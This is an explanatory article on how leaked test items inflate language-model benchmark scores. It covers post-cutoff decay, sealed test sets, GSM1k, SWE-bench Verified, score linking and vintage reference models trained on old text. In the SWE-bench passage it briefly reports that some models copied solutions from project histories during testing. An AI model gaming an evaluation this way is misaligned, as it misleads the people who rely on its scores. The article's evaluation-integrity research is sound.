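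The early boundaries may reflect the questions more than the models. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early boundary in a model such as Claude Sonnet 4 could mark the end of its first phase of pretraining. But in their results, models from nine companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, have a first boundary in the second half of February 2023, and it is unlikely that so many developers ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. The questions from March 2023 seem to have been unusually hard. Gemini 2.0 Flash has knowledge up to mid-2024, yet its score fell from 1.61 on the February questions to 1.11 on the March ones, and was back at 1.54 by May.

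These estimates are also the wrong dates to use for declaring a model clean. LLMLagBench estimates the earliest probable end of a model's knowledge, and the training data may include later material. gpt-oss-120b, whose estimated boundary is August 2023, still averaged 0.24 on events from 2024, compared with 0.11 on events from 2025. Test questions can also enter during post-training, as happened with Olmo 3, without necessarily affecting what the model knows about the news. An evaluator choosing a clean reference model should use the latest date on which it could have been trained, which for a model with public weights is its release date. The estimated boundary is more useful for deciding where in a series of scores to look for a change.

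### Scores before and after the cutoff

If leaked items inflate a model's score, the model should do better on items published before its training cutoff than on later ones. This drop is called post-cutoff decay, and evaluators often treat it as a sign of contamination. In a well-known example, LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with their publication dates, reports clear decay in several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, much like the earlier observation about GPT-4 and Codeforces.

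In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) examined how reliable this signal is. An earlier project, RealMath, had used a language model to turn mathematics papers into questions and had found no decay, although such papers are common in training data. Zhang and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from the preprint site arXiv, covering May 2023 to June 2025, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions from their theorems. Each question had one definite answer and required more than five steps of reasoning. After another model and people checked the questions, 1,643 remained, drawn from 1,098 papers and spread roughly evenly across the months.

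The researchers gave them to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. None of the models could search the web.

Accuracy averaged 2.19 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff than on earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). In physics, all eight models did better on the later papers, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. In mathematics, six did better, but Llama 3.3 dropped by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. With about 850 mathematics questions, chance can easily move one model's figure by 3 points, so neither drop is strong evidence by itself.

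The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats the eight models' results in each of the two subjects as 16 independent observations, even though all the models answered the same questions. If the later physics questions happened to be easier, all eight models' physics scores would rise together.

Errors in the assumed cutoffs could have hidden some decay. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study uses January 2025, but LLMLagBench puts the last boundary in June 2024. If June 2024 is right, seven of the 21 months that the study counts as "before" belong after the cutoff, and a true drop of 6 points would look like a drop of 4. This error would make a drop look smaller, but it couldn't turn one into the 5.9-point rise that the study found for this model in physics.

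### The same papers with blanks to fill in

Zhang and colleagues next made a second kind of question from the papers by blanking out five meaningful terms in each abstract. In an abstract about the "symplectic Schur process", for example, a model has to supply the word "symplectic". To answer the o4-mini question from the same paper, it has to calculate the limit of a determinant. Remembering the abstract would help a great deal with filling in the blank, but very little with this calculation.

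On the papers from RealMath, the fill-in-the-blank scores did fall after the cutoff. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, dropped by 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two automatic measures of matching words also fell.

The evidence from the study's own papers is weaker. The researchers tested three models on 400 of them, and the judge's scores fell by 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points after the models' cutoffs. Four hundred abstracts with five blanks each give about 2,000 answers, and the difference between two halves of such a set varies by about 2 points by chance. On one of the word-matching measures, Llama 4 Scout did slightly better after its cutoff. The scores mostly changed in the expected direction, but only the RealMath figures are large enough to be strong evidence.

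An experiment with known contamination had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from the public training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and made one question of each kind from each paper. They ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents using influence functions, which estimate how much a training document affected a particular answer. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 31 of the 40 cases and in the top three in all of them. For the o4-mini reasoning questions, it ranked first in only seven cases and in the top three in ten. The sample is small, and this kind of ranking probably favors questions that repeat a document's words.

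The models could have trained on the source papers but not on the o4-mini questions, which didn't exist yet. The flat scores therefore suggest that training on a paper helps little with a new and difficult question about it. This is somewhat reassuring for benchmark makers who can't avoid old sources, though it may not hold when a source, such as a published bug fix, contains the answer itself.

### What rewriting does to the drop

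Zhang and colleagues ran a test with problems that had themselves been public. They took 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 and had o4-mini rewrite each one so that the same algorithm still solved it. For example, a task about finding two numbers in an array with a given sum became one about finding two weights in a list with a given total, and the example inputs and outputs changed to match. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown decay on the original problems, but it was no longer clear on the rewritten ones. The researchers plot this result but don't state the size of the decay on either set, so it is hard to judge how complete the change was.

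They also wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events and had o4-mini reword the questions but not the answer options. The table gives the change in accuracy after the cutoff, in percentage points.

| Model | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 | −5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 | +2.8 |

Rewording left about two-thirds of the drop for GPT-4o-mini, removed most of it for GPT-3.5 Turbo and turned GPT-4's drop into a rise. On news questions, some of the drop should remain after any rewording, because a model can't know about events after its training data ends. That missing knowledge would lower scores even if no test item had leaked. Contest problems are better for detecting leaks, because solving one doesn't require knowledge of recent events.

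The LiveCodeBench result has two possible explanations. The models may have memorised the original wording, in which case their scores on the rewritten problems are close to clean. Or the rewriting may have changed how hard the problems were, by different amounts in different months. Earlier evidence is a reason not to assume the first explanation in general, because rewording the leaked MMLU items barely lowered the score of the model that Chai and colleagues had contaminated. But that model had seen each item three times shortly before the test, which is much heavier exposure than most items get in pretraining, so rewording may work only when memorisation is weak.

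### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

Because every score is a clean score plus inflation, a comparison of older with newer items always contains two differences:

**score on older items − score on newer items = difference in clean scores + difference in inflation**

The difference in clean scores is zero only if the two groups of items are equally hard for the model. Harder new items cause a drop without any contamination, and easier ones can hide contamination. Suppose a model has 3 points of inflation on the older items and the newer ones are 5 points easier. Its score is then 2 points higher on the newer items, which is about the rise that Zhang and colleagues found. They suggest that newer questions may be easier because the number of papers on arXiv is growing fast and a larger share may now be trivial ones that yield easy questions. They also state that the lack of a drop does not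 rule out contamination.

Question difficulty drifts from month to month in LLMLagBench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.69 on questions about events in July 2021, 1.14 for August and 1.61 for September. Grok 4 went from 1.77 to 1.36 and back to 1.79, and Llama 3.3 shows the same dip. The August questions were harder, since a training cutoff would have kept scores low in September too. With only about thirty questions a month, such dips will happen now and then.

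A drop in scores is much better evidence of leaked items when its date changes with the model's cutoff. On the questions from April 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.17 and Grok 4 averaged 1.57. Hard questions can't explain that difference, since both models got the same ones. Evaluators can compare scores on mathematics or code in a similar way. If one model has a cutoff in October 2023 and another has a cutoff in July 2024, items from the months between could have leaked only to the second model, and items from after July 2024 to neither. If the second model's lead is larger on the in-between items than on the latest ones, leaks are a likely reason. A change in difficulty cancels out of this comparison if it shifts both models' scores by the same number of points. Often it won't, because harder items may lower the weaker model's score a lot and barely affect the stronger one's.

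Even a convincing drop is likely to understate the inflation, because it measures only the extra help a model gets on older items, and some kinds of exposure raise scores on both older and newer ones. In the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, Olmo 3 gained about as much on the unseen half of the puzzles as on the half it had trained on. If the unseen puzzles had been the newer ones, a before-and-after comparison would have detected almost none of the gain.

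## Sealing part of the questions and replacing them without losing the scale

Comparing older items with newer ones confuses leaks with changes in difficulty, because the items were written at different times. Benchmark makers can avoid this by writing all the items at once, publishing some and keeping the rest secret as a sealed set. If the public and sealed items start out equally hard, a later model that does better on the public ones has probably gained from training on them.

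### Splitting the items before release

The procedure has five steps.

1. One group of writers produces all the items in the same period, with the same instructions and the same kinds of source.
2. Before anyone outside the group sees an item, a random draw assigns each one to the public set or the sealed set.
3. The makers publish the public set along with a cryptographic hash of the sealed set.
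4. They run both sets on models that can't have seen either, and check that the scores agree.
5. They run both sets on every later model under the same conditions, and report both scores.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. When the makers release the sealed set, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the set is the original. A matching hash is evidence that the set hasn't changed, but it doesn't show whether anyone has read it. If the makers hash each item separately, so that they can release items one at a time, they should first add a long random string to each. Otherwise someone who suspects that a question is in the set could hash it and look for a match. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate,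 attaches a hash to each of its test profiles.

As with older and newer items, the gap between the public and sealed scores is the difference in clean scores plus the difference in inflation. The random draw makes the difference in clean scores small, and secrecy is supposed to keep inflation on the sealed items at zero. If it does, the gap roughly equals the inflation on the public items.

Training on the public items can also raise scores on the sealed ones, as it did on unseen MMLU questions in the experiment by Chai, Yu and Sakuma. If the leaked questions there had been a public set and the unseen ones a sealed set, the gap between public and sealed scores would have shown only 22.5 of the 34.5 points of inflation. Making the sealed items more like the public ones makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes this carry-over more likely. Apart from chance variation, the gap is best read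 as a lower limit on the inflation.

### How many items a sealed set needs

Chance alone can produce a gap. For right-or-wrong items, with *n* items in each set and an accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin on the gap is

**margin = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)**

With 500 items per set and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is 5 points, so a model with 4 points of inflation could show a gap anywhere from −1 to 9. Halving the margin requires four times as many items, and a margin of 2 points requires about 3,100 per set. Running the model several times on each item helps only a little, because it doesn't remove the chance differences between the items in the two sets.

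Good items take a long time to make. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a reasoning benchmark from Meta with 820 original problems, each of which took about 11 hours of expert work. At that rate, two sets of 3,100 would take about 30 person-years. GIM's problems are split unevenly, with 615 public and 205 private, which widens the margin of error. For right-or-wrong items at 80% accuracy, the margin would be 6.3 points, compared with 5.5 for two equal halves.

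Results from clean models can reduce the number of items needed. Suppose the share of clean models that solve an item correlates at 0.5 with whether the later model solves it. Adjusting for that share then removes a quarter of the variance, so about 2,300 items per set are enough for the 2-point margin.

Papers often report small differences in benchmark scores without a margin of error. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

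### GSM1k, a replica written later

Researchers at the data company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k as a private counterpart to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that had been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 remained after an independent second solution and a quality audit. The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

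The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Al-Lawati et al. and *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, give the largest drop as 13%, which probably comes from an earlier version of the GSM1k study. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Phi-2 lost 6 points, though it still solved more than half of GSM1k. With about 1,200 items in each set, the margin of error for the difference is 3.2 points at 80% accuracy, so drops of 6 and 8 points are unlikely to be chance.

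The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, had little or no gap. They may not have been trained on GSM8K, or they may have been trained on it and gained nothing because they could already solve such problems. The researchers lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A gap near zero is therefore poor evidence that a model had no exposure.

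GSM1k's main weakness is that its writers were imitating a test about three years old, so no random draw made the two sets equal. The team checked the match in several ways. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 solvers finished an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is from before 2021, scored almost the same on both sets. But both models are weak at arithmetic, and a model that fails nearly everything will score about the same on two sets even if one is harder. A mismatch of 2 or 3 points could have passed all these checks.

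### Sealed halves in newer benchmarks

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) did split its tasks at random, making 500 public and keeping 500 private. The benchmark tests how well AI agents use external software such as search engines and databases. Nineteen of the 20 models tested scored higher on the public half, and the exception, Kimi K2.5, scored 0.8 points lower. The average gap in favor of the public half was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models.

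Much of this gap may come from how the tasks happened to be split. At 65% accuracy, the margin of error for the difference between two sets of 500 tasks is 5.9 points, close to the average gap. Every model took the same two halves, so an easier public half would have raised all their public scores. OpenAI released o3 Pro in June 2025, months before the paper appeared, so it probably did not train on the public tasks. Yet every OpenAI model in the study, including o3 Pro, had a gap of at least 7 points. Subtracting the average gap of clean models would remove an advantage shared by all models. Differences between developers would remain, which Bandi and colleagues treat as a reason for an audit but do not call evidence of contamination.

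Patel and colleagues kept all 820 GIM problems private until they had finished their first leaderboard, which let them check the split between public and private sets on clean models. They scored 47 configurations of 22 models separately on each set, measuring ability in logits, a scale on which the whole leaderboard spans about 3. The median gap between the two scores was 0.13, and about one configuration in twenty had a gap above 0.45. Scores were not systematically higher on the public set.

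None of these gaps can come from contamination, so they show how large a gap can be without it. Patel and colleagues plan to review any later model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. Judging from their published intervals, that threshold would be roughly 0.12 logits, and about half of the clean configurations would have exceeded it. A threshold near 0.45 logits would raise far fewer false alarms but would miss moderate inflation.

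### How a seal fails

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the sealed items to the company's servers. The GSM1k team could only say it believed providers don't usually train on such data. Patel and colleagues rely on agreements that forbid it. Outsiders can't easily check whether that belief is right or whether providers keep the agreements, and each new test sends the items out again.

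If the sealed items get into training data, the sealed score rises and the gap closes, so a leak makes a model look less contaminated. To guard against this, GSM1k held back a few finished problems, and NitiBench+ has a reserve of 672 items to replace its test set if that set leaks. Makers could also divide the sealed set and use a new portion for each provider or each year, but smaller portions have wider margins of error.

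A developer can inflate its score on a sealed set without seeing the questions, by submitting many variants and publishing the best result. NitiBench+ cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models, which found providers doing this with dozens of private variants. Suppose a developer submits 20 variants, all with a true accuracy of 80%, to a sealed set of 500 items. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 3 points too high by luck. Limiting attempts reduces this inflation. Patel and colleagues also publish only aggregate results for the private problems, so nobody can reconstruct them from item-by-item scores.

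Keeping questions secret also makes it harder to check the benchmark's makers. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which developers commit to a frozen model beforehand and the organisers release the tasks afterwards. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) would record such commitments on a blockchain. AgentFairBench has a third party audit the private set without seeing it. These measures make it harder to change questions or models later, but none can prove that nobody copied the sealed questions.

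Some developers might agree to run the test inside a secure computing environment that hides the questions from the developers and the model from the testers. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes such systems and notes that encryption-based methods fail if the key leaks.

### When the answers were already public

Sealing can't protect answers that were public before the benchmark existed. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding models, consists of 500 real problems from 12 public software projects. Each problem's solution is in its project's history. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

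OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out parts of the description and the corrected code. A randomly chosen sealed half of the benchmark would have had the same exposure as the public half, so the gap between scores on the two halves would have been about zero.

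The benchmark also had many faulty items. Reviewers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model couldn't solve reliably and found serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that advice on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, at least 10 points of that 80.3% come from broken tasks, some of which accept incomplete solutions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had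 already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests from scratch. Sealing tests like these can keep their answers secret, because the answers don't exist anywhere else.

### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

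Al-Lawati and colleagues propose an alternative to keeping questions entirely secret, developing an idea also found in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). A model reads a question as a series of small pieces of text and stores intermediate results for each. It can answer the question using only these results and one further internal state, but training on the question requires the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues would therefore publish the stored results, the further state and the correct answer, and keep the text private.

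The internal states come from one "anchor" model, so evaluators would have to translate them for every other model. Related translation methods work better between models with similar designs. If the translation loses more information for one design than another, the scores will differ for reasons unrelated to ability, which would be a serious fault in a fixed reference.

The text may also be recoverable. Researchers have reconstructed inputs from stored states in some older designs, though much less successfully in newer ones. Anyone who has the anchor model might also be able to use a simpler attack, loading the states and prompting the model to repeat the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest withholding the anchor model where stronger protection matters, but then someone has to be trusted to keep it secret.

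### Linking a new set to the old one

Every sealed set of questions eventually leaks, gets too easy or loses the public's trust. Its replacement will be somewhat harder or easier, so the benchmark's makers need a way to convert scores between the two. They can find the conversion by giving both sets to models that were trained on neither, just as radiocarbon laboratories compared their two batches of oxalic acid by measuring one against the other.

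Suppose three clean models get these scores:

| Model | Old set | New set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 56 | 6 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| C | 78 | 70 | 8 |

The new set is 6 points harder on average, so a later model that scores 74 on it gets 80 on the old scale. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets has a standard deviation of 2 points across models. With only three models, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point average is about 5 points. With ten models and the same variation, it would be 1.4 points.

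The margin of every converted score then has to include the link's error. If the new set has 500 items, the later model's score has a margin of 3.8 points. Combining this with the link's 1.4 (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives 4.1. Replacing the set four times, with an independent error of 1.4 each time, raises the margin to 4.8. The increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the errors are random. If each link makes the new set look a point easier than it is, four links add up to 4 points of false decline.

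Adding a constant is also too simple when scores approach 0 or 100, where differences shrink. Patel and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives every item its own difficulty. Leaving aside a term for how lenient the grader is, the expected result is

**log-odds of the score = a(θ − b)**

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Once *a* and *b* are known, any mixture of old and new items can place a model on the same scale. To test this, the researchers left out each of the 47 configurations in turn, estimated the item values from the rest, and scored the missing one with those values. Its score never differed from the original by more than 0.063 logits. This is good evidence for models of the same generation, but much stronger models may find different items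 hard.

The first GIM values come entirely from clean models, so they could serve as a reference epoch. Patel and colleagues plan to retire any public item that models have memorised and then recalibrate the rest. If the recalibration includes exposed models, leaked items will look easier than they are and the scale will shift. Keeping the original values for the surviving items would avoid this.

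A link between benchmarks is less secure than the ratio between the two acids, because that ratio is the same in every laboratory, whereas a new question set may be harder for one developer's models than for another's. The link also depends on which models take both sets. While both are still sealed, the makers can use the newest models. Once the old set has leaked, only old and probably weak models will be clean for both, and the makers will have to extrapolate the link far beyond the scores it was based on.

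### Renewed tests and saturated ones

Some benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule. LiveBench draws new ones from recent sources, as *LLM Olympiad* describes. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) presents ArxivRoll, a system that creates a private set for each testing period and publishes it afterwards. Publication lets outsiders inspect the questions, which a permanent seal would prevent. The system also measures contamination by the gap between a model's scores on established public benchmarks and on the private set, but that gap includes the difference in difficulty between the tests. Each edition also needs a link to the one before to keep scores on the same scale.

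A question set can also stop being useful while staying clean. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to distinguish statistically. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied were saturated. Keeping the test data private made little difference, but the evidence for this is thin because only four of the 60 were private.

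FrontierMath has 300 mathematics questions, ranging from advanced undergraduate level to ones that Fields Medalists find challenging, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best result for 2025 as 40.7%. By September 2026, models had reached 94%, Benjamin Todd reported the next month in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

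Even if none of the questions had leaked, a model at 94% has only 18 left to get right. With independent errors, a rival would need about 97% for the difference to exceed the margin. Inflation is also hard to detect at this level, since a model with a clean score of 94% can gain at most 6 points. It is also hard to measure how much harder a replacement set is from the top models' scores, because they fail so few of the old questions. Makers should therefore write and link the replacement while the best models still score in the middle of the range. For FrontierMath, that would have meant starting around the end of 2025.

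## Keeping or training reference models from before the date

While all of a benchmark's questions are secret, its makers can use the newest models to check and link them. Once some questions are public, the makers need reference models from before the benchmark's date. They can keep an old model or train a new one only on text from before that date.

### Old models as a standard

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. It is in one respect a better reference material than oxalic acid, because it doesn't decay and copying doesn't use it up. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and researchers in 2026 still use its largest version, GPT-2 XL, as a baseline.

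The same model weights can get different scores on the same test. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, while *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 50.8%. The two teams probably presented or scored the questions differently. Anyone who keeps a reference model should therefore keep the testing procedure too.

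A model older than a benchmark can serve as a control for memorisation. Luo and colleagues took 5,362 HellaSwag items on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had a language model rewrite 2,048 of them in the prose of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, scored 66.2% on the original items and 54.0% on the rewritten ones. HellaSwag had been public for six years, so Qwen could have memorised the original wording. GPT-2 XL could not have, because OpenAI announced GPT-2 three months before HellaSwag came out, but its score also fell, from 48.2% to 41.2%. Guessing gets 25%, so both models lost about 30% of their lead over guessing. The unfamiliar prose is therefore enough to explain Qwen's drop.

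Old models are often too weak to help with newer tests. GPT-2 XL is certainly uncontaminated by MMLU, which appeared in 2020, but Yan and colleagues report that it scores only 25.3%, and guessing would get 25%. A score that close to chance doesn't show which questions are hard. On a test that involves repairing real software, GPT-2 XL would presumably score zero.

Companies also retire old models from their online services, and outsiders can't run a retired model unless its weights are public. Research models can be hard to find too. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, wanted to compare their models with DatedGPT but couldn't locate its weights. They copied its scores from the DatedGPT paper instead, which left them without DatedGPT scores for three of their seven tests.

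### A model that stops in 1930

Training a new model on old text lets researchers combine modern methods with a clean corpus. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie-1930-13b, the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to that date.

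They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. On average, talkie scored lower than the twin on standard tests, though it came close on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would be anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Levine and colleagues suspect that subject matter and scanning errors explain much of the rest of the gap. In their experiments, a model trained on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Contamination may also contribute, because the twin's web text could contain some of the test questions. The two models were trained on almost entirely different text, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes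 from leaked questions.

HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, is a cleaner test for talkie because Python dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues gave vintage and modern models of the same design some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model then had 100 attempts at every problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, although they improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small edits to an example. When one problem included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

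This is evidence about learning from examples, but it helps little in judging a modern model's HumanEval score. A model trained on millions of programs should do much better than talkie even if the test was not in its training data.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, but they do not seem to have done so. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be about four years behind the best models of 2026.

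Other groups have chosen other dates and languages. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the team plans to publish the training data and checkpoints. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models and a corpus of 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

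### How later text gets into an old corpus

Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but they found that talkie's output includes information about events after 1930. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had filtered the corpus with software that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the software evidently missed some documents.

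Some later documents get into the training data because their recorded date is wrong. A library record for a journal can give the year the series began, so a volume printed decades later may pass the date filter. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They traced its knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this kind of error.

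A document with the right date can contain later additions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with an updated preface from a 1960 edition. Transcription can also introduce modern text. Levine and colleagues found that AI transcription systems are more accurate than older scanning software but sometimes insert modern facts that aren't on the page.

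Post-training can also contaminate a reference model. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, and trained talkie to produce more replies like those Claude rated highly. A final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes talkie's behavior less true to its period, and the smaller version wrote in lists afterward. A judge that rewards correct answers to modern questions can pass on knowledge as well as style. The base version of talkie skips post-training, so it is the safer reference.

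Luo and colleagues tried to close this route by limiting the answers used for post-training to words from a historical source document and common function words. Yan and colleagues applied a similar rule to both questions and answers. The rule keeps out new vocabulary and most new facts, but modern models still influence which examples enter the training data.

Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie gave informed answers about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% (about nine of 1,025) of those after it. When an answer also had to include the correct year, the figures fell to 34.5% and zero.

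These low rates partly reflect poor recall. If talkie recalled leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, the 0.9% would imply that about 1.7% of the later events were in its data. The true share is probably higher, since a model is less likely to recall an event from one stray document than from hundreds of newspapers.

Most of these leaks don't matter for a modern benchmark. A newspaper from 1945 can't contain a question written in 2021, so a document in talkie's corpus would have to be misdated by about 90 years to reveal a HumanEval problem. So "contamination-free" is nearly right for HumanEval but would be wrong for a test about the 1930s.

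A long interval between the corpus and the benchmark protects against dating errors, but it also makes the reference model less capable. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, talkie and the largest model by Kelly and colleagues used similar amounts of training computation, about 2.0 × 10²² and 2.4 × 10²² operations. Kelly and colleagues' model, trained on web text up to 2024, scored 72.2% on HellaSwag, while talkie scored 49.8%. Exposure to HellaSwag may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. For a benchmark from 2026, a corpus that ends in 2020 would leave a reasonable margin for error with a much smaller loss of ability.

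### Models for successive years

Finance researchers already train models on text up to recent dates to test whether a model can predict share prices from the news. A model trained on reports of a crash will seem to predict it, a problem they call lookahead bias. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. TiMaGPT, an earlier series of twelve small models, covers 2011 to 2022, according to *Wieszcz-XIX*.

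Recent web text is easier to date safely than old books. Yan and colleagues sort pages by the date a crawler collected them. A page collected in 2015 may be from the 1990s, but it can't contain anything written after 2015.

Kelly and colleagues trained their models on web text in chronological order and saved a checkpoint at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens in total. The design saves a lot of computation, but a later checkpoint has had more training as well as newer text, so a higher score could come from either.

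DatedGPT avoids this problem. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. All have the same 1.3-billion-parameter design, and each was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They then post-trained each model using text from its own year. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models on tests that all appeared after 2017.

| End of training data | ARC-Challenge (school science) | HellaSwag | PIQA (everyday physics) | MMLU |
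|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 32.4 | 47.4 | 68.9 | 23.1 |
| 2017 | 32.7 | 50.7 | 70.4 | 23.1 |
| 2024 | 34.6 | 53.6 | 70.7 | 23.7 |

The 2.9-point rise on HellaSwag between the last two rows need not come from contamination, because the score had already risen by 3.3 points between 2013 and 2017, before the test existed. Changes in web text or luck in training can evidently move a clean score by that much. The MMLU scores can't show whether contamination had an effect, because all three models score at the level of guessing.

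The clearest estimate from these models of how much contamination inflates results comes from a test on share prices. Yan and colleagues had the models classify 61,290 company news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean test, each model classified headlines from the year after its training data ended. In the exposed test, the 2024 model classified all the headlines, including those about events whose outcome it might have read.

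They then measured how much the next day's return rose when the model's rating rose by one standard deviation. It rose by 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the clean test and 33.0 in the exposed one. If the 2024 model is otherwise no better at reading headlines, exposure inflated the result by 4.7 basis points, or 14% of the exposed figure. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. This is larger because it measures the return associated with differences between the clean and exposed ratings, so subtracting it from the exposed result wouldn't give the clean one.

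Exposure to later text doesn't help with every task. Kelly and colleagues used their models' internal representations of news to choose monthly portfolios. Portfolios chosen with the fine-tuned yearly models earned more than those chosen with the fine-tuned final checkpoint, even though the final checkpoint was trained on text from the whole period. They suggest that later text can change a model's representations without making them more useful for predicting returns. Yet in the headline test by Yan and colleagues, the final checkpoint of the same series did better than the yearly ones, at 32.7 basis points against 29.6. Inflation on one task is therefore a poor predictor of inflation on another.

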